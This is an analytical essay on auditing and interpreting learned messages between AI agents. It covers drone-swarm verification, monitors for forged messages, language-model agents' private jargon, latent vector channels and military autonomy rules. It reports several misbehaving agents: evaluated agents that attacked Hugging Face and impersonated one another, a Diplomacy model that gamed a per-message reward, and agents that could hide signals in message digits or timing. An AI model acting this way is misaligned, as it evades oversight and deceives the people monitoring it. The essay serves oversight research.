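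Some of the reported results also conflict. One requirement is that the drones have at least a 70 percent probability of capturing three or more targets. Another is that they have at least a 50 percent probability of capturing all the targets within 200 steps. With three targets and 200-step missions, these are the same event. Yet Farooq and Iqbal report that the drones met the first requirement and failed the second, with a probability of 43.8 percent, so the reported total of 16 out of 18 requirements met can't be right.

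The requirement that the team always stays connected by radio has a similar problem. The model gives it a probability of 94.3 percent when drones start at uniformly random positions. But two drones placed at random on this grid are within the eight-cell radio range only 34 percent of the time. In a team of five, any given drone would therefore start out of range of all the others in at least 0.66⁴, or 19 percent, of missions. Either the starting positions weren't uniformly random as described, or the 94.3 percent figure is wrong.

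### Where the trees go wrong

Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 percent of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when a drone had at least three neighbors in radio range, and only 7 percent when another drone was within two cells. They say this is why the safety results carried over better than the others. But the error rate in each situation also depends on how often the drones were in it, which these shares don't show. If only 1 percent of decisions were made within two cells of another drone, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 15 percent of them.

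This matters for an operator whose drones take off from one spot instead of random positions. Farooq and Iqbal propose rerunning the check with the new starting positions and the old trees. But most of the disagreements occurred when a drone had many neighbors in range, as it would in a tight formation, so the engineer should measure the trees' fidelity again before rerunning the check.

### Where the 1 percent limit comes from

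Farooq and Iqbal attribute the limit to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, which they cite as specifying a probability of less than 1 percent that unmanned aircraft lose separation. They cite the 1983 edition of *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, which the agency's summary describes as a warning to pilots about midair collisions, with an emphasis on better education and scanning techniques. The 2022 edition has one short paragraph on unmanned aircraft, which advises pilots to watch out for them. It sets no probability limit and isn't binding.

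The 1 percent limit is therefore best treated as the researchers' own choice, and it applies to a single mission. With a 0.3 percent risk of collision per mission, a swarm that flies 100 missions has a 26 percent chance of at least one collision.

### What the check reveals about the messages

When Farooq and Iqbal added the communication features, the trees' fidelity rose from 89.4 to 94.7 percent. This increase doesn't establish that the drones respond to the symbols, because one of the added features is the number of neighbors in range. That feature accounts for 12 percent of the trees' splits, more than any other except the distance to the nearest target. To measure what the symbols contribute, the experimenters would have to remove only the symbols and keep the neighbor count.

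Another result suggests that the messages matter little for collisions. When Farooq and Iqbal let the random movers in the model depend on messages as well as positions, the collision probability changed by less than 0.03 percentage points. The drones may avoid each other mostly by position, and if so, the collision result barely tests their communication.

Three of the 18 requirements mention messages directly, and Farooq and Iqbal report that the drones met all three:

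| Requirement | Minimum probability |
|---|---|
| Every sent message eventually arrives | 80% |
| After every received message, the receiver eventually changes its action | 70% |
| If a drone finds a target, another drone eventually sends the symbol for "found" | 85% |

The requirement about delivery concerns the radio link and can be checked without knowing what any symbol means.

The requirement that actions change doesn't test whether the message caused the change. A drone that flies north and then east meets the requirement even if it ignores every message. Only replacing the message, as is done when measuring CIC, would test for a cause.

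The trees would make it easy to test how the received symbol affects an agent's actions. The engineer could take a logged situation, replace the symbol with each of the other 127, and follow the tree to the resulting actions. The engineer would then need to repeat the most striking cases on the network. Farooq and Iqbal don't report such a test.

The third requirement depends on a translation. It requires another drone to send the symbol m_found within 10 steps of the discovery, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified this symbol among the 128. A common symbol could also meet the requirement by chance. In a team of five, the other four drones send 40 messages in 10 steps. If m_found made up 5 percent of all messages and the messages were independent, there would be an 87 percent chance of it appearing at least once in those 40, whether or not any drone had found a target.

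The printed formula is weaker still:

P≥0.85 [◇ (found ⇒ ◇ team aware)].

The first ◇ means that the statement in parentheses has to be true at only one moment of the mission. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this one is true at any moment when nobody has found a target. Almost every mission therefore meets the requirement at its first step. With □ in place of the first ◇, the formula would cover every discovery.

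The same researchers tried to interpret a similar code in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026). They used clustering to assign 16 symbols to four themes: symbols 1 to 4 for target discovery, 5 to 8 for obstacle avoidance, 9 to 12 for coordination requests and 13 to 16 for status updates. Training gives symbols no particular order, so the researchers presumably renumbered them afterwards. They didn't test the themes by altering messages, and the result doesn't identify m_found in a separately trained code with 128 symbols.

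### Which claims need a translation?

Codes are arbitrary because renaming the symbols for every drone at once doesn't change what the drones do. A claim needs a translation only if this renaming could change whether it is true. Claims about collisions, boundaries or captured targets don't need one, because they describe only what the drones do. The same is true of the claims that no symbol can send the runner into a closed sector and that the runner's action depends on the symbol it receives, since both hold whatever the symbols are called.

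A claim about what a particular symbol means can become false when the symbols are renamed. Such claims include that a drone announces every target it finds, that its reports are true, or that it approaches a target only after another drone has confirmed it. To verify one of these claims, an engineer must first decode the relevant symbols and test the decoding on both senders and receivers, because a proof based on a wrong decoding will be about a different event.

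Translation may become useful even for collision checks as teams grow. The estimate adds up the probabilities for all pairs, so it becomes more pessimistic with every added drone. With 10 drones and a probability of 0.03 percent per pair, the sum is 45 × 0.03 = 1.35 percent, which is over the limit. Farooq and Iqbal suggest adding assumptions such as "a drone sends the symbol for 'avoid' at least 90 percent of the time when another is within three cells". That would tighten the estimate, but the engineer would have to find the right symbol and show that the drones use it this way.

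### Monitoring the channel during a mission

Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining their check with monitoring during operation, which they did not test. Other researchers have built monitors for learned channels, and these don't need a translation either.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes a filter in which a detector flags abnormal messages and a second network replaces them with its best reconstruction of the originals. Disabling either part made the team coordinate worse under attack. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), a network classifies each incoming message as reliable or unreliable, using the message together with the receiver's own observation and memory. Its training data include normal, random and deliberately misleading messages, with labels that depend on whether the message favors the best action. The network can therefore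 learn that a symbol is misleading in a given situation without anyone knowing what the symbol means.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) object in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that learned filters come with no guarantee, especially against an attacker who adapts to them. They instead have the receiver form every possible subset of a fixed size from its incoming messages, choose an action for each subset, and take the most common choice. In a team of seven drones, each receives six messages. If each subset contains one message and two messages are forged, the forged ones can't change the result when the other four lead to the same action.

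The guarantee applies only if an attacker controls fewer than half of the messages and the rest carry overlapping information. If only one scout sees the target, its correct report could be outvoted just as a forged one would be.

Monitors can also look for faulty agents instead of faulty messages. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests this on simulated traffic lights that exchange learned messages. Without examining the content of the messages, the method records how each light behaves and how likely it is to use each of its communication links, then flags the lights that stand out. In a test with 25 lights, a tenth of which received inverted traffic data, a faulty light got a higher suspicion score than a healthy one in 84 percent of comparisons. When the faulty lights instead all aimed for the same signal phase, a version that used behavior alone ranked the faulty light higher in 92 percent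 of comparisons.

Murimi's detector works on a completed recording, and in these tests it was given the share of faulty lights in advance. None of the attacks altered messages directly, so the results don't show whether the method would catch a drone that flies normally while sending false reports.

A simpler monitor could be based on Farooq and Iqbal's model. Of its 48 kinds of situation, four never occurred in the missions used to estimate how the other drones move, so the model's probabilities there are guesses. Software on each drone could raise an alarm when the drone enters one of these four, using only positions and the number of neighbors. The operator would then know that the collision estimate no longer applies.

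## Are messages between language-model agents easier to read?

Language models learn human language before anyone puts them in a team, so designers don't need a special training objective to tie their messages to words. Many teams of language models write to each other in English. But training or long interaction can change how they write, and some newer systems pass vectors directly from one model to another instead of words.

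### Seventy thousand readable messages

Ordinary text has two advantages over a learned code. A language model can report things the system's designers did not anticipate, such as a crosswind, and an analyst can get a first idea of what a message means without access to the sender's observations.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published an investigation in August. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

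The investigators could read this material, but only afterwards. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 580 hours to read it all, or more than 14 working weeks. Language models can read faster, but MINT Research reports that those used in the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

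The agents had also developed their own conventions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP acquired practical force on the agents' message board. A reader who knows the English word STOP still has to find out whether an agent that received it was supposed to drop its work at once or finish the current step. Some agents impersonated others, so the name on a message didn't prove who had written it, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

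### Text after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change what language models write without making it unreadable. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such changes in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They trained a large language model to play and kept the full record of its games, including its messages, private reasoning and commands to the game software.

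Each record runs to about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to tag the text. They fed the records to a second language model, which represents each token internally as a list of numbers x. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one,

z = ReLU(W · x + b),

where W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its training favors lists in which most entries are zero. Each of the 262,000 entries is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognizable topic or style. Yan and colleagues measured which features became more or less common during training. Another language model then described these features and grouped related ones into "meta-features".

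The meta-features included adopting the persona of Napoleon, dividing the map into spheres of influence, asking questions to gather intelligence, and switching to foreign languages mid-conversation. The tags come from a second model, so they describe the text and not the internal workings of the model that wrote it.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions were useful. Readers got two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and had to say which was which, with or without a description as a hint. When the readers were language models, 26 of 29 meta-features improved their accuracy significantly. The second test had 32 human participants, and the results were much more mixed:

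| Hint | Change in people's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres | +52 |
| Growing focus on opposing Germany | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | +35 |
| Switching to foreign languages | −28 |

The hint about foreign languages had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the excerpts people saw contained no foreign language. The study collected 277 responses for 18 hints, or about 15 per hint, so the figure for each hint is rough.

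The test was also easier than it sounds, because the experimenters chose one excerpt in each pair from passages where the feature was active. Suppose the hint is that the Napoleon persona becomes more common, and the late excerpt was chosen because it contains Napoleon. A reader who picks the excerpt with Napoleon will be right even if the persona was just as common early in training. The test therefore measures whether people can recognize the behavior from its description more than whether the behavior changed. When the experimenters drew both excerpts at random, single features still improved the language models' accuracy by 7 points on average, compared with 8 when one excerpt was chosen for the feature. The experimenters don't give this comparison for meta-features.

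In another experiment, the researchers added ten of the discovered behaviors to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper describes ten games per condition and reports a t-statistic of 2.91, but with the published spreads, that value corresponds to 20 games per condition. Ten games would give about 2.06, which just misses the usual threshold for significance.

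The model learned to send duplicate messages, a change that had little to do with communication. The reward included 0.02 for every message sent during certain phases of the game, so 50 messages were worth as much as capturing one of the centers that players compete for. The model also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Someone who didn't know about the message reward might read a repeated alliance offer as persistence, when the reward is the likelier explanation.

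### Familiar words with private meanings

Agents can also change their language without further training. In September 2026, the New York company Emergence published a simulation called Emergence World 2, with eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Each of seven towns used a single language model, the eighth used a mixture, and most ran for 16 days. According to Baronchelli, nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent would introduce a phrase, others would adopt it, and soon they used it without explaining it.

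For example, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists other phrases the agents used. In the GPT-5.5 town, agents used "clean null" 863 times. It came to mean the verified absence of a signal, which they then cited as evidence. In the Claude town, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim, and agents used it 1,065 times.

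Such phrases can be more misleading than arbitrary symbols. An analyst who sees symbol C knows that its meaning has to be worked out, but one who reads "clean null" may assume it means that a search found nothing and not check. However, a complete text record often includes the first uses of a phrase, when the agents may still have been explaining it. An analyst can trace "cold hands" back to those messages and compile a glossary.

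Baronchelli has studied this process for two decades using the Naming Game, in which agents meet in pairs, propose names for something and learn from each encounter. The agents can settle on one of the competing names without a leader. He argues that we can strongly expect some conventions to arise, but may not be able to predict the particular terms.

News reports disagree about how much of the agents' text was opaque. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, which draws on the full report, gives 40 percent of messages for Gemini, 35 percent for OpenAI's model and 30 percent for Claude. La Nación gives nearly 55, 50 and over 40 percent, and describes these as messages the researchers couldn't understand. The higher figures may be peaks from the first days, but that is a guess. According to The Insider, other language models rated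 the messages by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The percentages are therefore estimates, not the share of messages that people failed to decipher.

Jargon and opacity didn't always go together. Agents in the Mistral town repeated the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that past actions would count against them. Yet La Nación reports that opacity in that town nearly always stayed below 5 percent. In the two most opaque towns, the GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini agents became wordy, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, an article in the Bulgarian outlet Actualno.

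The evidence on language doesn't support a claim by Satya Nitta, who heads Emergence. *Нова притеснителна симулация* quotes him as saying there is clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. Agents that shorten familiar ideas to save words would produce the same record as agents trying to keep people from understanding them. The Insider notes that the report itself warns against treating shared jargon as a sign of intentional concealment, and Baronchelli points out that the study is a preprint in which each town ran only once.

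Language models can move further from English under tighter limits. *GlossoGen* (2026) put them in a simulated emergency, gave them different information and restricted how much they could send. With the right combination of limits, model ability and a postmortem stage, the agents developed new languages that had productive grammatical rules and that newcomers could learn. Some models too weak to create such a language could sometimes learn one.

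An investigator might therefore teach the language to a separate model and ask it to translate. But a model that uses the language correctly in a task may still translate it inaccurately into English, so the investigator would need to check the translations against situations whose facts they already know.

### Vectors in place of words

A language model normally writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and an output layer converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking a token discards most of what was in the hidden state, so some designers let models send each other hidden states instead, which researchers call latent messages.

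*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines latent messages with text. When an agent answers a question, it first produces a hidden state and feeds this back into itself as the next input, without converting it into a token. It does this six times, then writes a short conclusion in words, such as "My answer is B". The other agents receive the six hidden states and the written conclusion as part of their input for the next round.

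Six vectors can hold far more information than six tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the small model used for the main experiments, a token is one of about 128,000 possibilities, or 17 bits. A hidden state has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. The agents surely use only a fraction of this capacity.

Training runs the model on each question twice. In one run, the model learns to write a full explanation and then the answer. In the other, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The objective is

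L = α · L_hybrid + β · L_text + γ · L_align.

L_hybrid is low when the model predicts the right answer after the vectors, and L_text is low when it predicts the right explanation and answer in words. L_align pulls the model's internal activations in the vector run toward those in the text run, just before the answer (at the word "is" in "My answer is B"). In a second stage, agents train on conversations that include each other's vectors.

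The alignment term applies to the state the model reaches after producing the vectors, so it doesn't tie individual vectors to individual sentences of the explanation. The model can still write an explanation in words when asked, but that is a separate output, and the vectors it sent may have contained different information.

Mou and colleagues tested teams of three agents that discussed each question over two rounds:

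| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanations in text | 58.4% | 505 |
| Vectors and short text (HyLaT) | 57.8% | 72 |
| Vectors only, trained that way | 56.2% | 57 |
| Vectors only, using agents trained with both | 50.3% | 56 |

*Averages over eight sets of questions.*

They take the drop to 50.3 percent as a sign that agents need the text to follow one another over several rounds. But agents trained with vectors alone from the start reached 56.2 percent, so most of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar input, the same problem that affects muting tests. A single agent scored 46.2 percent, but it was the original model without any of this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from communication.

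To find out what the vectors were doing, Mou and colleagues examined attention, which determines how much each earlier position contributes to the model's next output. In an example about how people feel when a stranger hugs them, an agent attended mostly to the other agent's vectors when it began producing its second-round vectors. When it wrote its answer, it attended to the other agent's text and to its own vectors. This is consistent with information passing from one agent's vectors to the next. But a model can attend strongly to a vector that makes no difference to its answer, and the researchers caution that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations.

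They also plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found separate clusters for questions from five datasets, such as medical and commonsense questions. They conclude that the vectors are organized by content rather than surface form. But the datasets also differ in format, which could partly explain the clusters. Even if the clusters reflect topic, knowing that a message concerns medicine doesn't reveal what the agent concluded or why.

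Adding moderate random noise to the vectors hardly changed the team's accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the text, which still contained the unaltered answer. Accuracy would also hold steady if receivers made little use of the vectors. A better test would keep the sentence "My answer is B" and replace the vectors with ones from another question, as Zhang and Emu did with other latent channels.

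Some latent messages stay closer to words. In a method called Cipher, which Mou and colleagues used for comparison, the sender transmits an average of the vectors for all the words in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. A scout that gives "north" a probability of 0.6 and "east" 0.4 would send

0.6 · v(north) + 0.4 · v(east).

Looking up the nearest word would probably give "north", but the reader would lose the scout's doubt, which the runner might have used. An analyst could try something similar with HyLaT by passing each vector through the model's output layer and listing the most likely words. This would produce words for any message, just as looking up the nearest English sentence would. Mou and colleagues call decoding the vectors highly challenging and leave it to future work.

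### What moved the receiver?

Suppose the scout and the runner are both language models. The scout writes "Target in the north, confirmed by cold hands", and the runner flies north. The runner may have responded to the direction, to the claim that the target was confirmed, or to its own heat sensor. It may also have received six vectors that the operator can't read. If the operator asks the runner why it flew north, the answer is more text that needs testing too.

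Readable text makes the substitution test easier to design, because an analyst can change one part of the meaning while keeping the sentence natural. If the glossary is right, replacing "cold hands" with "independent reviewers" should not change the runner's behavior. A runner that ignores the phrase would pass this test too, so the analyst should also try "confirmed by nobody" and check that the runner becomes more hesitant.

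Another useful control is to reword the whole message without changing its meaning. If the runner goes north after "Target in the north" but circles after "You'll find the target up north", it is responding to something in the wording that a reader would probably overlook.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run with each version of a message isn't enough. If the runner flies north 80 percent of the time after one message and 60 percent after another, the analyst needs about 80 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is practical in a simulator that can restore the same situation. Investigators who have only the messages from an incident can't rerun it. They can read what an agent received just before it acted, but they can't tell whether a different message would have changed its action.

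## What can the operator of a drone swarm check?

An operator who wants investigators to be able to rerun an incident has to decide before takeoff what the drones will record and who can run copies of their software. The messages may be harder or easier to interpret depending on whether engineers wrote the format or the drones learned a code in training.

### What swarms send each other today

Public information on swarms in use comes mostly from journalists and company announcements. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, describes several. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets small drones fly to a chosen area and circle there until an operator assigns them targets. The drones stay in radio contact with each other. Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025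 with one scout and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers attacked it automatically. The company says it has now tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, makes drones attack targets in order of priority, and if one drone goes down, another takes over its target.

The American company Shield AI tested a mixed drone swarm in Oklahoma using its Hivemind software. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя*, citing the website Defence Blog, a large V-BAT drone relayed updated tasks and coordinates by radio to faster Hornet attack drones, and the software changed routes and reassigned targets during the flight.

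Each of Russia's V2U attack drones has wings of a different color, which signals its place in the order of attack. If a red drone misses the most important target, the orange drone behind it takes over.

| System | What the drones reportedly exchange | Message format |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Radio messages of unspecified content | Undisclosed |
| Swarmer | Not described | Undisclosed |
| Nemyx | Messages that coordinate attacks by priority | Undisclosed |
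| Hivemind test | Tasks and coordinates | Undisclosed |
| V2U | Wing colors | Designed |

The radio systems in the table probably use a message format that engineers wrote by hand, because tasks, coordinates and priorities fit easily into one. This is an inference, since the reports don't describe the messages. They also don't confirm that any swarm in use or under flight test sends learned messages, and there seems to be no public confirmation elsewhere. It is unclear how the drones communicated in the first combat swarm, which Israel used in Gaza in 2021.

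A designed code doesn't prevent mistakes. Anyone could learn the V2U's colors in a minute, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may still go before its turn and take its followers with it. A radio log wouldn't show this, so an investigator would need the camera footage.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, also gives a reason to doubt that learned coordination is already in the field. Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning drones that plan, navigate, find targets and choose how to strike by themselves. But the paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, and it isn't clear how they distinguish the two.

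### A learned channel in simulation

Researchers are training drone swarms that send learned messages. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which up to five drones provide radio coverage for up to ten users moving on the ground in a 100-by-100-meter area. Each drone senses only nearby users, and two drones can communicate only when the signal between them is at least ten times as strong as the noise.

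Each drone's network converts its own position and velocity into a vector. It does the same for every user the drone senses, then uses attention to combine the users' vectors into a weighted average. Ten times a second, the drone sends a 64-number message based on these vectors to every drone in radio range. The receiver takes another weighted average of its own vector and the messages it gets, and uses the result to choose its acceleration.

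A team of five drones covered 76 percent of ten users when the drones exchanged messages and 65 percent when they didn't. Of the covered users, 12 percent were within reach of more than one drone with messages and 19 percent without, which suggests that the messages helped the drones divide up the area. These figures are averages over three training runs, with spreads of 2 to 3 percentage points for coverage.

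Fan and colleagues don't explain whether they retrained the silent team or switched off the messages of a trained one. If they switched off the messages, unfamiliar input could account for part of the gap. That risk is smaller here than in most muting tests, because drones also receive no messages during training when they fly out of range.

The paper doesn't attempt to interpret the messages.

### What the rules require

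The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Darius and colleagues define emergent behavior as behavior of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. By that definition, testing one drone at a time would not be enough.

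The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This passage comes closest to requiring readable messages, but it is open to interpretation. Designers have to provide what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of a failure, and the directive doesn't specify who the relevant personnel are. A developer could argue that complete logs and documented training methods are sufficient, while an auditor could reply that nobody can explain a strike without knowing what the scout reported to the bombers.

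The directive is more specific about the operator's controls. They must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These provisions cover communication between the drones and the operator, and the directive has no separate rule for messages between drones.

How a swarm uses its messages could still affect how much review it needs. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator selected, even if software then prioritizes them and times the attack. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing, but most fully autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. On this reading, a swarm would still be semi-autonomous if its drones used a learned code only to divide the operator's targets among themselves.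 If a scout could use the code to add its own targets, the swarm would need the senior officials' approval.

The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a relay swarm like the one Fan and colleagues simulated. An unarmed scout that finds targets for bombers is a harder case because it may count as part of a weapon system. Bondar and Mande want to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets, wherever it runs.

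The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by September 3), followed by annual reviews. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the department must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days, but an outsider might not learn of the notice.

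A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense to ask how the department would offset the risks of any revision that speeds up deployment or compresses testing and verification. Tests of learned messages would be easy to cut, since the current text doesn't mention them.

International rules are less developed. According to the Congressional Research Service, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014, but international forums still have not agreed on a definition. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, partly out of concern about who would be accountable. The United States does not support a ban. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. A ban would keep the most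 autonomous swarms out of use, but without an agreed definition of these weapons, states are unlikely to agree soon on how readable their messages must be.

Project teams don't always follow existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, which the department's 2021 guidelines encourage. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

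### What an auditor can check, and when

For a swarm with learned messages, the possible checks depend on the stage of its life.

| Stage | Check | Who can do it | Access needed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Limit the possible messages, or prescribe their format | Developer, at the buyer's request | Training program and simulator | Which messages can occur. With a learned code, their meaning stays open |
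| Testing before use | Replace messages in saved situations, and compare with a team trained on a scrambled channel | Developer or government testers | Networks, training program and a simulator that can restore a saved state | Whether messages affect behavior, and whether a proposed decoding predicts the effect |
| Testing before use | Jam the channel and send forged messages during test flights | Government testers | Finished drones and their radio keys | How the real swarm reacts to missing or false messages |
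| In flight | Watch for broken limits on area, time or distance, and for unfamiliar situations | Operator, with automatic alarms | Live position data and a working radio link | That something has gone wrong, but rarely why |
| After the mission | Decode the log and compare it with what the drones sensed | Developer or investigator | Messages and sensor data with matching times | What a drone probably reported, and whether it was true |
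| After the mission | Rerun the incident with a different message | Developer or investigator | Networks, saved internal states and a simulator | Whether another message would probably have changed the outcome |

An operator alone can do only the in-flight check. The other checks all require the developer's cooperation or a government test team, so the buyer has to secure access in the contract.

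An operator can't realistically read the messages during flight, even if they are in English. If seven drones each send ten messages a second, as in the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the operator would get 70 a second. Software has to pick out the ones that deserve attention, and it can do so based on the drones' behavior. Under the directive, for example, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits on time and area has to stop or get further input from the operator. Software can raise an alarm for this by checking the time and the weapon's position, without decoding any messages.

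The test flights are worth the expense even after thorough simulation, because a simulator can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the training, such as that messages always arrive on time. The directive's definition of a failure lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes, so a test plan that never disrupts the channel would miss them.

### How large is the log?

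Storage is not the obstacle. Choosing one of 128 symbols takes 7 bits. If each of seven drones broadcasts one symbol at each of 200 steps, the log needs

7 × 200 × 7 = 9,800 bits,

or 1,225 bytes, which is about half a page of plain text. If each message is a vector of 64 numbers at 32 bits each, the log needs

7 × 200 × 64 × 32 = 2,867,200 bits,

or about 358 kilobytes. Separate messages to each of the six other drones would multiply both figures by six. At ten steps a second, 200 steps last only 20 seconds, but an hour of broadcast vectors would still take just 65 megabytes.

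A decoder also needs what the drones sensed. In the simulation with ten ground users, each drone's input is at most 54 numbers, with four for its own position and velocity and five for each user. Recording these numbers for seven drones over 200 steps adds about 302 kilobytes. Video from real cameras takes far more space, but an ordinary memory card can hold hours of it.

Getting the log back may be harder. A drone that hits its target destroys whatever it has stored. Seven drones would have to transmit about 143 kilobits a second to send all their vectors to the operator live, and jamming could block that link when the record matters most. The surviving drones can keep copies of the messages they received, and a relay like the V-BAT could keep everything it passes on. But neither would have the lost drone's sensor data, so an investigator would know what the drone sent but couldn't check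 whether it was true.

### Time, access and missing concepts

For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal's check and a full set of single-message replacements would together take about ten hours of computing. That is feasible, but it covers only one set of conditions, and retraining can change the message code, so developers have to repeat the tests. The directive also requires proof, before deployment, that engineers can reprogram a system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Correcting a learned swarm quickly leaves less time to test how the correction affected its messages.

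Developers could reduce this work by retraining only the parts of the network that steer the drone and freezing the parts that produce messages. The same observation would then produce the same message as before, so the sender's half of a decoding table would remain valid. The auditor would still have to test how the receivers respond.

Staff may be scarcer than computers. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon office that helps teach project teams about the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

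Most of the stronger tests also require access to the networks, including their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Companies have commercial reasons to keep weights secret. Bondar and Mande observe that every drone manufacturer supplies its own control software, and argue that the military should own the layer that coordinates drones from different makers. The Oklahoma test involved drones from two companies. If such drones exchanged learned messages, an auditor would need access to both companies' networks, because the code would be split between the sender's network and the receiver's.

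Testers who don't have the network's weights can still put a drone's computer on a bench, feed it recorded sensor data, and change one incoming message. They need the radio keys to do this. They usually can't restore the network's memory at a chosen moment, so they have to replay the mission from the start each time, which only works if the same inputs produce the same behavior. A contract could require the developer to provide a way to save and restore the full state, which would let testers change a message at a chosen moment without seeing the weights.

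More time and access wouldn't solve the problem of missing concepts. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the messages depend on a weighted average over all the users a drone senses, so a message may indicate roughly where the drone's group of users is heading rather than where any single user is. An analyst who trains one probe per user to predict that user's position might get poor results and conclude that the messages contain little. To test for the group's average movement, the analyst would first have to think of it, which is more likely if they know how the network computes its messages.

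### Do operators need to read the messages at all?

One side of this dispute holds that an operator needs reliable limits on what the swarm does but doesn't need to understand its messages. The rules give this view some support. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's summary that the current directive ensures weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and withstand manipulation. Testers can check the geographic limits and the off switch without interpreting the messages. They can also send forged messages and see whether the swarm breaks its limits.

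Engineers can enforce some limits outside the learned networks. For example, a separate program could release a weapon only against a target on the operator's list. A garbled, forged or misunderstood message could then send a drone to the wrong place, but it couldn't add a target to the list. This protection depends on how accurately the program recognizes listed targets, which it does using sensors rather than messages.

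The argument for reading the messages is strongest where a swarm does harm without breaking any limit. Suppose a scout's message leads two bombers to attack a farm vehicle within the permitted area and time. The directive calls this an unintended engagement. The scout may have mistaken the vehicle for a military one, or it may have reported the vehicle correctly and the bombers misinterpreted the message. A record of flight paths looks the same in both cases, but the engineers have to fix the scout's image recognition in the first and the bombers' response to the message in the second.

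Bondar and Mande call for systematic analysis after missions and mention tools that trace how a model reached a decision. In a swarm, such a trace has to cover more than one drone, so it has to include the messages between them. Investigators may not have to translate those messages. They could rerun the incident with the scout's message for a military truck, and then with its message for a tractor, to see whether the bombers distinguish between the two. But to choose those messages, they already have to know what the scout sends when it sees each vehicle.

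A prescribed format would avoid much of this work. Engineers would define fields such as target type, position and confidence, and anyone with the specification could read the log. The format would also help drones from different manufacturers work together. Bondar and Mande consider this essential, and separately trained codes would prevent it.

The fields keep their meaning only if ordinary software fills them in from the sensors. If a learned policy fills them in, it can learn to encode other information in them. A scout that reports positions to the nearest centimeter could learn to use the last digit as a signal, and the bombers could learn to respond to it. Even when ordinary software writes the content, a policy that decides when to send can communicate through timing. A designer can limit both kinds of signal by rounding the values and sending at fixed intervals.

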